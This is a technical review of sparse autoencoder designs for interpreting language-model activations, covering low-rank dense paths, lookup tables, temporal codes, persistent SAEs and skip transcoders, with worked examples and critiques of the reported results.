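The singular vectors of J rank the input directions by how strongly the model passes on a change along them. In Gemma 2 2B, Noroozi and colleagues keep the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions, which they call the live subspace, and project the activation onto it:

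h_live = V_live V_liveᵀ h

This method discards the remaining 768 "quiet" directions and trains an SAE on h_live. The projection is the opposite of the PC1 bypass, since the dictionary keeps the directions that matter most downstream and loses the rest.

The quiet directions also matter. In tests by Noroozi and colleagues, the projection without an SAE recovered 92% to 95% of the loss that deleting the activation would cause. The SAE on the live subspace recovered 89% to 94%, compared with 97% to 99% for an SAE trained on the full activation. Adding the exact quiet part back to the live-subspace SAE's reconstruction raised its recovery to 99%.

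That last version is a hybrid whose dense component, the quiet part, has 768 dimensions, a third of the space. With that many extra coefficients, matching or slightly beating an ordinary SAE's reconstruction is a weak result. The case for the method depends on whether its latents are more useful.

The evidence that the projection improves probing is mixed. On SAEBench, probes limited to a few entries of the activation did better after the projection for every size of live subspace tested. On a broader benchmark of 113 tasks, the projection made no difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. With an SAE in place, the projection mostly didn't help, and it gave a consistent gain in only one of the four main settings on SAEBench.

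Most of the improvement over earlier SAEs came from a new design that Noroozi and colleagues call a matched filter SAE. It applies a learned linear map to the activation, then uses the same unit-length atoms to detect and rebuild features. They introduced the map as a learnable form of whitening, and probing accuracy fell markedly without it. As with whitening, rescaling the space before choosing latents helps probing more than removing directions does.

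### Starting the dictionary in the active subspace

Another approach uses the geometry of the activations only to choose where training starts. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention outputs, which occupy a smaller part of the space than the residual stream does.

Their measure is the effective rank. They divide the singular values of the activations by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

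effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while four with proportions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. In several model families, the effective rank is about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss takes 39% of the directions for an attention output and 97% for the residual stream.

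Wang and colleagues exclude activations with extremely large norms when they calculate effective rank. Those tokens account for most of the variance on PC1, so the finding that the residual stream uses 90% of its dimensions is consistent with PC1 holding 97% of the variance when all tokens are included.

Low rank is a problem for SAEs because many latents never activate. Wang and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays silent over 10 million tokens. A randomly initialised atom points largely into dimensions that the activations hardly use, so it has little chance of being selected, and a latent that is never selected never learns. The remedy is to project the random atoms onto the top singular vectors of the data before training:

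W_D ← W_D V_active V_activeᵀ

The encoder starts as the transpose of the result. Training is otherwise unchanged, so atoms can later leave the subspace. The starting subspace has 768 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

With 32,768 latents, this starting point cut the number of dead latents from about 16,000 to 4 and the reconstruction error from 0.334 to 0.317. An existing remedy, an extra loss term that trains dead latents, left 55 dead with an error of 0.322. With a million latents, the starting point alone still left many latents dead. Combined with an optimiser that updates only the latents in use, it reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Random subspaces of the same kind made training worse on every measure, so the choice of directions matters.

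Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause of dead latents, but they also say the causal mechanism is unresolved. Their evidence is a strong correlation across layers and activation types, and the success of the remedy.

The method removes nothing and adds no dense component, so the dictionary still has to represent any dense structure with latents. Its benefits are also marginal for activations that aren't low-rank. By this measure, those include most of the residual stream, where the dense latents that motivate hybrid models occur.

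## Training a low-rank path alongside the dictionary

Principal components depend only on variance, so a dense component built from them doesn't account for which directions a dictionary could represent sparsely. In joint training, the dense component and the dictionary adapt to each other. Deng and colleagues used joint training to test their hypothesis that activations contain a low-rank, dense part that the model needs but that doesn't suit a sparse description, and that many persistent dense latents come from the SAE representing this part.

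They added a linear bottleneck in parallel with an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the notation of the general hybrid form, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + U V x + D z

The matrix V compresses the activation to r signed numbers, and U expands them back to the activation's original dimension. A dictionary of 16,384 latents, the size that *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* used on the same layer, has about 75.5 million weights in its encoder and decoder. At rank 24, U and V add about 110,000 weights, or 0.15%, as many as 24 extra latents would.

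Deng and colleagues tried the bottleneck with two types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch. If a batch has two tokens, the first with pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the second with 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an average budget of two latents per token means BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

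A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from nested parts of its dictionary, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and then all of them. *VFUSE* (2026), which applies such SAEs to a protein model, gives the loss as

Σ wᵢ ‖x − x̂⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

where x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ uses only the first mᵢ latents and wᵢ is a weight. Early latents therefore have to capture broad features. This reduces absorption, in which a feature's main latents fail to activate. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the absorption rate at 40 active latents was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, while the variance explained was slightly lower, at 70% against 72%.

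### How one error trains both paths

Both paths learn from the same error, e = x − x̂. With ‖e‖² as the loss, a gradient step changes U in proportion to e (V x)ᵀ and changes the atom of latent j in proportion to zⱼ e. So the low-rank path learns from every token, while an atom learns only from tokens on which its latent is active, which is one token in 200 for a latent with a density of 0.5%.

A simplified case shows the consequence. Suppose a signal with an average square of 1 lies along one line. The bottleneck rebuilds a fraction p of it on every token, and a latent that is active on a third of tokens rebuilds a further fraction q there. If the signal is equally strong on all tokens, the loss is

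⅓ (1 − p − q)² + ⅔ (1 − p)²

When training starts from p = q = 0, p initially grows three times as fast as q. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1 and q = 0, because only the bottleneck covers the other two thirds of the tokens. The latent's share, q, therefore rises for a while and then falls back to zero.

If an antipodal pair of latents covers every token, any p and q that add up to 1 give zero error. This is an example of the non-unique splits discussed earlier. Plain gradient descent starting from zero stops at p = ⅔ and q = ⅓, with both latents still in use.

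The sparsity budget can break this tie. As the bottleneck takes over part of the signal, the pair's values shrink. BatchTopK keeps only the largest values, so it may drop the pair in favor of latents that reduce the error more. With a large budget, it could keep the pair.

### Why joint training can depart from the principal components

A linear bottleneck trained without a dictionary finds the top principal subspace. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) derives this for a zero-mean activation with covariance matrix Σ and a reconstruction P x, where P projects onto r dimensions. The expected error is

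E‖x − P x‖² = tr[(I − P) Σ] = tr Σ − tr(P Σ)

The total variance tr Σ doesn't depend on P, so minimising the error means choosing the r dimensions that capture the most variance, which are the top r principal components. If the variances along the three principal components are 9, 4 and 1, the best rank-1 bottleneck keeps the first and leaves an error of 5.

Training determines only the subspace of the low-rank path, not the axes within it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) notes that one can multiply V by any invertible matrix G and U by its inverse without changing the output, since U G⁻¹ G V = U V. The 24 numbers in a bottleneck therefore have no natural axes, and a meaning assigned to one of them could be lost under a different, equally good G.

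When a bottleneck is trained alongside a dictionary, its target becomes x − b − D z, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Suppose direction A has a value of +2 or −2 on every token, for a variance of 4, and direction B has a value of 30 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, for a variance of almost 9. A rank-1 bottleneck trained alone learns B because B has more variance. But the dictionary can represent B with a single latent that is active on only 1% of tokens, whereas A needs two latents with opposite directions, one of which is active on every token. The hybrid therefore uses the fewest active latents when the bottleneck represents A and the dictionary represents B.

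Fitting the parts one after the other can miss this solution. If the bottleneck is trained first, it learns B, and the dictionary has to use an active latent for A on every token. If the dictionary is trained first and is allowed enough active latents per token, it learns both directions, leaving nothing for the bottleneck to learn. Joint training can at least reach this solution, although gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

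### Fewer dense latents and better probes

In their abstract, Deng and colleagues report that a rank-24 bottleneck reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. They say it also improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation for both SAE types at matched sparsity, but the abstract doesn't include the sizes of these gains.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses 113 classification tasks for sparse probing on the same layer. For each task, the procedure ranks latents by how much their average values differ between the two classes, then trains a classifier on the one, two or five latents with the largest differences. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents most relevant to one concept disables only that concept's classifier.

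Some of the improvement could come from freeing places in the sparsity budget for more specific latents. In the earlier example, dense latents filled nearly seven of 80 places, so removing 84% of them would free between five and six places per token.

A comparison at matched sparsity doesn't count the bottleneck's 24 coefficients. With a total budget of 64 coefficients, a fair comparison would allow the hybrid only 40 active latents. The extra coefficients matter less for probing, because a classifier restricted to a few latents can't use them directly.

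The PC1 bypass, by contrast, barely changed average probing accuracy, although changes on single tasks ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. If the rank-24 gain is clearly larger, it must come from directions beyond PC1 or from joint training. The two experiments used different tasks and numbers of latents, so comparing them can't show which. The natural comparison would be a bypass that removed the top 24 principal components before training.

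### Removing the scaffold

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part a "computational scaffold" and identify it with the top principal components and with outlier dimensions, which are individual entries of the activation vector with unusually large values. So on this layer, joint training learned a subspace close to the one a bottleneck trained alone would have learned.

Removing the scaffold raised the next-token loss 7.5-fold, while removing the top 24 principal components raised it only 2.8-fold, even though Deng and colleagues describe the two as geometrically near-identical.

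In Neuronpedia's evaluation of the same layer, the normal loss is 2.94, so a 2.8-fold rise would bring it to 8.2 and a 7.5-fold rise to 22. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Deleting the whole activation raises the loss to 12.44, almost the same value.

Deleting 24 directions seems to have raised the loss more than deleting all 2,304, although the two evaluations may have used different text. A 7.5-fold rise would stay below 12.45 only if the normal loss were under 1.66, which is unlikely for ordinary text. The 24 directions can't contain more information than the whole activation, so the extra loss must come from how later layers respond to what remains. Those layers receive a vector unlike any in training and make confident wrong predictions from it.

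This may help explain why two similar subspaces could have such different effects. Suppose a massive activation has the value (1,000, 0). Removing the horizontal direction leaves nothing. Removing a direction tilted by 5° leaves about (8, −87), even though that direction has a cosine of 0.996 with the horizontal and would count as nearly identical. If ordinary tokens have vertical values of around 10, the −87 is a large false signal where the activation was originally zero. PC1 is less prone to this problem because massive activations largely determine its direction.

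Normalisation can add to the damage. The model rescales the residual stream before each later sublayer and before the unembedding, so removing a large component enlarges everything that remains. Two ablations that leave activations of different lengths will therefore distort the remaining content by different amounts.

An explanation more favourable to Deng and colleagues is that the bottleneck found a direction that PCA missed. If two 24-dimensional subspaces share 23 directions and are orthogonal in the last, their average squared cosine is still 23/24, or 0.96. The direction PCA missed could have low variance but a large effect on the output. Joint training could find such a direction if the dictionary represents it badly, but the training loss has no term for its effect on later layers.

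To help separate these explanations, one could tilt the top 24 principal components at random until their overlap with the originals matched the scaffold's, then remove the tilted set. If the loss rose about 7.5-fold again, a small misalignment would be enough to explain the result. If it rose about 2.8-fold, the scaffold's particular directions would matter.

Ablation shows that the scaffold is necessary in the sense that later layers need these directions to have values within their normal range, but not that those values carry much information about each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss depended heavily on PC1, even though its coefficient mainly separated the first token from the rest.

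Replacing the scaffold's coefficients with values from other tokens would better test what information they carry, since each coefficient would stay within its usual range. The result can still depend on how the values are replaced. GPT-2's top latents recurred at a high rate when Delisle and Tan replaced only nonzero values with other nonzero values, but at a rate of 4% when they replaced values on every token with random draws.

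### Deleting hundreds of latents instead

Deng and colleagues also tried to remove the same content through the sparse dictionary. Ablating the 787 latents most aligned with the scaffold raised the loss 2.9-fold. They conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly, across so many latents that deleting hundreds leaves much of it in place. This conclusion holds only if the latents come from an SAE without a bottleneck, because in a hybrid the bottleneck would still supply the signal.

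The 2.9 figure is much smaller than 7.5 but close to the 2.8-fold rise from removing the top principal components. If misalignment inflated the 7.5, the 787 latents may capture most of what the scaffold captures, and the dictionary would be inefficient but not especially redundant. The 2.9 could also be too high, because deleting only some latents can break the cancellations that Delisle and Tan found among latents aligned with PC1.

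In the remaining test, a classifier identified the topic of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, with 98.7% accuracy. Removing the scaffold reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating 2,048 topic-aligned latents barely changed it. If topic information lies in a dense subspace, that would be consistent with the context-binding latents of Sun and colleagues, which separate different subjects within a document.

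The drop to chance means much more if the classifier was fitted after the removal. A classifier fitted to intact activations can fail on altered ones because its inputs have shifted. For example, if its decision boundary lies at 50 along a scaffold direction, setting that direction to zero puts every question on the same side. If a classifier fitted after the removal also scored at chance, the other 2,280 dimensions would contain no topic information that such a classifier could use. That would be surprising, because words specific to a subject should leave traces in many directions.

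### A second component that reads the latents

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, also trained a second component jointly with an SAE, but this component takes the SAE's latents as input instead of the activation. The motivation is that concepts change meaning in combination. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin proposes that networks encode both which concepts are present and how they combine, and calls this dual encoding.

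Leaving out constants, the reconstruction is

x̂ = D z + W z + N(z)

W z is a linear function of the latents, and N(z) depends on products of pairs of them. Each latent i has a vector vᵢ of 300 learned numbers, and N starts from

½ [(Σ vᵢ zᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢ zᵢ)²]

with the squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only the products of different latents. For instance, if two latents have values 2 and 3 and their entries in v are 1 and 0.5, the result is ½ (3.5² − 2² − 1.5²) = 3, which equals 2 × 1.5.

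Claflin tested the design on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 50,000 latents and five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The sequential version trained the SAE first, then trained the second component to predict its error. This reduced the reconstruction error from 0.367 to 0.281 (23%). Joint training reduced it from 0.275 to 0.162 (41%).

These percentages don't show that joint training is better, because they are measured against different baselines. The sequential test limited the SAE to 250 active latents, while the joint model used 1,024. Claflin also reports a loss of 0.136 for the ordinary 50,000-latent SAE trained in the first stage. If that loss is on the same scale as the joint model's, the ordinary SAE did better.

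The linear part accounts for most of the gain, at 95.5% of the size of the correction in the sequential version. But D z + W z equals (D + W) z, so a single decoder could replace both matrices. W adds no expressive power unless it also acts on latents that the TopK rule discards, which Claflin's equations don't indicate. In the sequential version, W may have corrected a decoder that wasn't fitted to 250 active latents. In the joint version, the extra matrix may have changed how quickly training progressed. Neither effect would be evidence for a separate kind of encoding.

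Claflin also measured KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding products of latents to the linear map therefore improved the reduction by one percentage point. Claflin acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap and that most feature computation may be of lower order.

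Joint training also split the latents into a group with small weights and a group with larger ones. Claflin takes this as a sign that the small-weight latents specialise in combining concepts, since a larger share of their total weight lies in W and N. But that pattern is partly arithmetic, because a latent with small weights in the ordinary SAE path will have a larger share elsewhere unless its other weights shrink as well.

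The best evidence that the interactions are meaningful comes from an intervention. Claflin trained another SAE on the 300 numbers inside N and selected the feature that responded most strongly to texts varying in formality and emotion. Fixing this feature at different values changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the two factors couldn't explain separately (p = 0.027). Fixing a feature that didn't respond to the texts had no such effect. The result concerns one feature in one layer, and the meaning of these features wasn't clear from the tokens that activated them most strongly, which were mostly words such as "that" and closing brackets.

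## Separate paths for what the token, the context or the layer input predicts

Deng and colleagues limited only the rank of their dense component, so they had to work out afterwards what it had learned. Restricting the component's input instead partly determines in advance what it can represent. For example, a component that receives only the identity of the current token cannot represent anything else about the text.

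### One vector for each vocabulary item

Mean subtraction uses the same vector for every token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, use a separate vector for each item in the model's vocabulary. Their reconstruction is

x̂ = b + T[t] + D z(x)

where t is the current token and T is a lookup table with one row per vocabulary item. The encoder is that of an ordinary SAE and still receives the whole activation.

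As a one-dimensional example, suppose the token "cat" has activations of 9 and 11 in two contexts, and "the" has activations of 1 and 3. The overall mean is 6 and the variance is 17. A table with 10 in the row for "cat" and 2 in the row for "the" is off by 1 on every activation, so it explains 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. The dictionary then only has to describe how each context shifts a token's activation from its average.

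Real activations also depend strongly on the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token in the vocabulary through the model, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and compared the resulting activations with those from ordinary prompts. More than 20% of the time, the closest match in the vocabulary was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one. This held at every layer they tested, even in a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

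An ordinary SAE has to rebuild this token-specific part with latents. Some short word sequences appear over a million times as often as others in training text, so the loss rewards latents that rebuild common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm examined a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and found lower reconstruction error on more common tokens. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

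These estimates depend on what counts as rebuilding a token. At layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to some token presented without context, but a latent for medical topics would also respond to "doctor" on its own. Reading individual latents is more direct but covers few of them. Dooms and Wilhelm judged that more than half of the first 21 latents in the layer-8 SAE were uninteresting reconstructions, such as latents for "told", "example" and "recipe".

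### Training the lookup table

Each row of the table starts as a multiple α of the token's context-free activation, and the encoder weights start at 1 − α times their usual size, so that both paths contribute from the start. Dooms and Wilhelm found that α = 0.5 worked well throughout. The table's share stayed close to that value during training, at about 0.5 to 0.6 in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 and 0.4 to 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B.

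A row learns only when its token appears, so the table needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. With 30 active latents out of 12,288, the average latent is active on about ten tokens in each training batch of 4,096. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 items, so the average item appears about once in twelve batches, roughly 120 times less often than the average latent is active. This agrees with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that a learning rate up to 100 times the rate for the other weights worked.

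The table adds 3% to 5% to training time, but it is large. For GPT-2 Small it has about 39 million parameters, twice as many as the encoder and decoder of a 12,288-latent SAE combined. For Gemma 2 2B it would have 590 million. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping rows only for the most common tokens if memory is a problem.

### Gains from the lookup table

On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents and reached their final error 6 to 10 times sooner in training. Dooms and Wilhelm disclose that, because of a mistake, the ReLU version's table did not learn in the main comparison. The best evidence therefore comes from the TopK SAEs, which they also trained on layers 5 to 11.

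They repeated the TopK comparison on three layers of Pythia-1.4B with 50 active latents. Splicing in the ordinary SAE raised the next-token loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% at layers 12, 16 and 20. Adding the table reduced these increases to 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The relative improvement shrank from 41% at layer 12 to 22% at layer 20, as one would expect if later layers depend more on context. The SAEs were undertrained, with only 70 million training tokens each.

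The table also changed what the latents respond to. Fewer than 5% of the latents in the tokenized SAEs activated on any token presented alone. This test favours the method, because the table starts from the activations of tokens presented alone. A better test shortened the text on which each latent fired most strongly, to find how many of the last few tokens were needed to activate it. More of the tokenized SAEs' latents needed at least three tokens.

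Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU. Consistency rose from 3.4 to 4.2 for TopK but fell slightly for ReLU. Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary because the sample is small.

Each row of the lookup table is active on exactly one vocabulary item, so unlike with the low-rank path, there is no need to infer from examples when it applies. It is less clear what a row represents. The row for "bank" could combine the word's spelling, its several meanings and the words that tend to follow it, and knowing the token doesn't separate these.

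### Predicting an activation from earlier tokens

A token's activation also depends on the text before it, and much of the information from that text changes slowly. For instance, the subject of a document stays the same for hundreds of tokens. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that seem to represent such context. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which gives this slowly changing information a separate component.

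Lubana and colleagues argue that the SAE loss, which sums over tokens with the same sparsity budget for each, builds in two assumptions. In Bayesian terms, minimising it amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next, and that the number of features needed stays constant through a text. They found that neither assumption fits language models. The number of dimensions that activations occupy grew steadily with position in the text, and up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the preceding 500 activations. By chance, 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22%.

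TFA describes the activation at position t as

x̂_t = D (z_p + z_n)

where z_p is the predictable code and z_n is the novel code. Both use the same dictionary D, but only z_n has to be sparse. An attention layer produces z_p. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average of vectors computed from the earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encoder then receives what remains:

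z_n = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p))

where σ is TopK or BatchTopK. The training loss is the squared error of the combined reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty on z_n alone:

mean ‖x_t − D (z_p + z_n)‖² + λ R(z_n)

Suppose the earlier activations are (4, 0) and (4, 4), the attention weights are one half each, and the current activation is (6, 2). Leaving the dictionary aside, the weighted average is (4, 2). TFA scales this average by 1.4 to fit the current activation as well as possible. The predictable part is then (5.6, 2.8), and the novel part is the remainder, (0.4, −0.8), which is at a right angle to the predictable part.

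TFA's "predictable" component is the part of the current activation that a mixture of earlier activations can reconstruct. It isn't a forecast made before the token arrives, because the attention weights and the scaling factor both depend on the current activation.

### How the two codes divide the activation

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, TFA and the BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance, and the TopK SAE explained 78%. Results on stories and code were just as close. The predictable component did not improve reconstruction, so the case for TFA depends on how informative its two parts are.

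The predictable code supplied about 80% of the length of the reconstruction on web text but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel code explained 66%. A component can add a lot of length but explain little variance if it mostly reconstructs something that changes little from token to token. Some of what the predictable code represents may therefore be close to the mean activation, which an ordinary SAE stores in its bias.

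When Lubana and colleagues trained the predictor on its own, it explained 40% of the variance, more than twice its share in the full model. So the novel code probably represents much that earlier tokens could have predicted. As with the jointly trained low-rank path, the loss doesn't determine which part represents a signal that both can represent.

The same competition appears during training. The novel code dominated at first, since reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it, and the predictor took over later. In some runs the novel code then took over again and the predictor became useless. This happened often in Llama models until the team replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable code never dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest splitting the loss in two, so that the predictor must reconstruct the whole activation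 and the novel code must reconstruct only what the predictor misses.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

To test whether the predictable code follows slow signals, Lubana and colleagues split each sequence of activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves of equal energy. They then measured how similarly each code and each half arrange the tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. The novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75, and ordinary SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54. The two codes therefore separated slow signals from fast ones as intended, although an attention average over many earlier tokens changes slowly almost by construction.

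The same concern affects the experiment on events in stories. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events, while the other codes showed little similarity in either case. But tokens within an event are also closer together, so a code that drifted steadily with position would also be more similar within events. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would show whether the boundaries matter.

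Another test compared 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable code, the similarity between the verb and the subject was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, but it differed sharply in the SAE codes. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the predictable code represents the correct reading. A code that is insensitive to individual words would also be stable, which weakens this evidence.

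An intervention provides better evidence. The team arranged nine words in a graph and gave the model a 500-token random walk along its edges. After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the graph, which it could have learned only from the context. The predictable code reproduced the graph's layout, while the novel code and the ordinary SAEs reproduced it only partly. When the team used the predictable code to replace the final token's representation with that of another word, the predictions shifted to that word's neighbours for only four of the nine words. No other code produced such a shift.

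TFA's predictable code also separated the user's words from the assistant's in 1,000 chat transcripts, even though the model TFA was trained on had no chat training. The latents in the novel code, like those in an ordinary SAE, mostly represented particular topics or kinds of wording, such as university life or slang.

TFA did less well in a later comparison, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), which retrained it on Gemma 2 2B with 20 active novel latents and half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues had used. TFA explained 62% of the variance, against 73% for a BatchTopK SAE, and its novel latents scored 0.78 on automated interpretability, against 0.87 for the SAE. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the shorter training may have affected the result, since TFA's predictor improves late in training.

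They also point out that the predictor is large. Its attention layer works on codes of 16,384 numbers and has about 1.07 billion weights, 14 times as many as the SAE. Lubana and colleagues found that the attention patterns have low rank and that a much narrower attention layer reconstructed about as well, so most of these weights may be unnecessary.

### A timescale for each latent

Luo and colleagues model slow signals inside the dictionary instead of adding a separate component. They first showed that after a latent of an ordinary SAE fires, later activations still project more than average onto its atom. For example, if the average projection is 1, rises to 5 when the latent fires, and is still 3 sixteen tokens later, half of the rise has persisted. This persistence declined slowly in real documents but fell to almost nothing in text assembled from unrelated sentences.

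The effect is too small to help an ordinary SAE much. When the team let each latent's previous value contribute to the current reconstruction, the error fell by 0.9% in Pythia-160M and by 0.4% in Gemma 2 2B. They therefore trained the latents and their timescales together. In a persistent SAE, latent j has a sparse value a_j on each token and a state h_j that accumulates those values:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

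The decoder takes the state as input. Each λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 0.999 that sets how quickly the state decays. If a latent fires once with a value of 10 and λ is 0.1, its state is 9 on that token, 0.9 on the next and 0.09 after that. If λ is 0.9, the state starts at 1 and is still 0.35 ten tokens later.

Most learned timescales were short. In Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of latents had a λ below about 0.45, so their states lost more than half their value with each token. The distribution hardly changed with different starting values. Larger models had longer timescales, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

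The persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, the same as BatchTopK. Only about 23 of its latents fired on each token, but about 560 had a state above zero. When Luo and colleagues limited every decoder to its 20 largest inputs, the persistent SAE explained 68.9% and BatchTopK 71.7%, so the leftover states account for part of the persistent SAE's accuracy. A latent that fires on 5% of tokens can have a nonzero state on almost all of them, so it can carry a dense signal even though its firing density is low.

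Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the largest λ "slow" (164 per dictionary). In Gemma, descriptions of the slow latents predicted those latents' activity with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. Slow latents were relatively more active on punctuation and conjunctions, and fast latents on nouns.

The slow latents were much better as a group at representing the subject of a text. The team joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the subject at each token. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 with the states of the slowest 1% of latents, 0.56 with a random 1%, and 0.83 with the whole dictionary.

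Some of this comes from averaging over tokens, which makes a constant subject easier to detect. Smoothing every latent of an ordinary SAE with a fixed λ of 0.9 raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.91 when the classifier could use the whole dictionary, higher than the persistent SAE's. But the smoothed SAE explained only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a retrained decoder. The persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the subject information in a few latents while reconstructing the activation about as well as before.

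A second test concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in text that the agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained classifiers at the end of such text and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Classifiers using fast latents or ordinary SAEs fell towards chance, while those using the slow states kept a clearer signal.

The decay rates alone can't explain this. The largest λ among the five slow Gemma latents that the team describes individually is 0.918, which leaves 1.4% of a state after 50 tokens and essentially nothing after 350. These latents would have to fire again to preserve the signal, which is possible if the model's activations still reflect the earlier text. Luo and colleagues also suspect that repeated firing contributes.

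### Transcoders and the skip connection

A transcoder has the structure of an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. Its latents therefore describe the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE trained on the output describes only the result.

A sparse transcoder can't easily imitate the simplest part of an MLP, which is whatever it does to every input in the same linear way. As long as the same k latents stay active, the transcoder acts as a linear map of rank at most k. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, note that the corresponding map in a real MLP has a relatively high rank. They add a full linear term, called a skip connection, that doesn't pass through the latents:

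f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁ x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

For example, suppose a one-dimensional MLP outputs 0.5x, plus x − 1 whenever x is above 1. Without a skip connection, a transcoder needs one latent for positive x, another for negative x, and a third for the bend at 1. For x = 3, two latents are active, contributing 1.5 and 2. With W_skip = 0.5, the transcoder needs only the third latent, which is active when x is above 1.

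W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the MLP's average output, so at the beginning of training the transcoder returns that average for every input. W_skip adds only about 590,000 weights in Pythia-160M, compared with some 50 million in the sparse part.

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs, and transcoders with and without the skip connection. They tested automatically written descriptions of the latents. In the detection test, a model used the description to decide whether a passage activates the latent. In the fuzzing test, it decided whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Each cell gives the results for the SAE, plain transcoder and skip transcoder, in that order. A dash means there was no plain transcoder.

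| Model and active latents | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Rise in next-token loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
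| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Most of the gain in interpretability over SAEs came from imitating the MLP, since the plain transcoder already showed most of that gain. The skip connection added one to four points and cut the rise in loss by 41% with 32 active latents and 60% with 64. This comparison covers only one small model. The plain transcoder also did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, although more active latents should help, so differences between training runs may account for part of the effect.

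The interpretability scores cover only the latents, not W_skip, which is a full-rank map and can write in as many directions as the activation has dimensions on every token. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip for future work and suggested studying its singular vectors. They believe that with W_skip, the latents don't need to reproduce the linear part of the MLP.

The skip connection also lets a transcoder approximate the whole residual stream after the MLP. The MLP adds its output to the stream, so adding the identity matrix to W_skip gives this approximation. The dense component then includes everything that earlier layers added to the stream, and the sparse part describes only what this MLP contributes.

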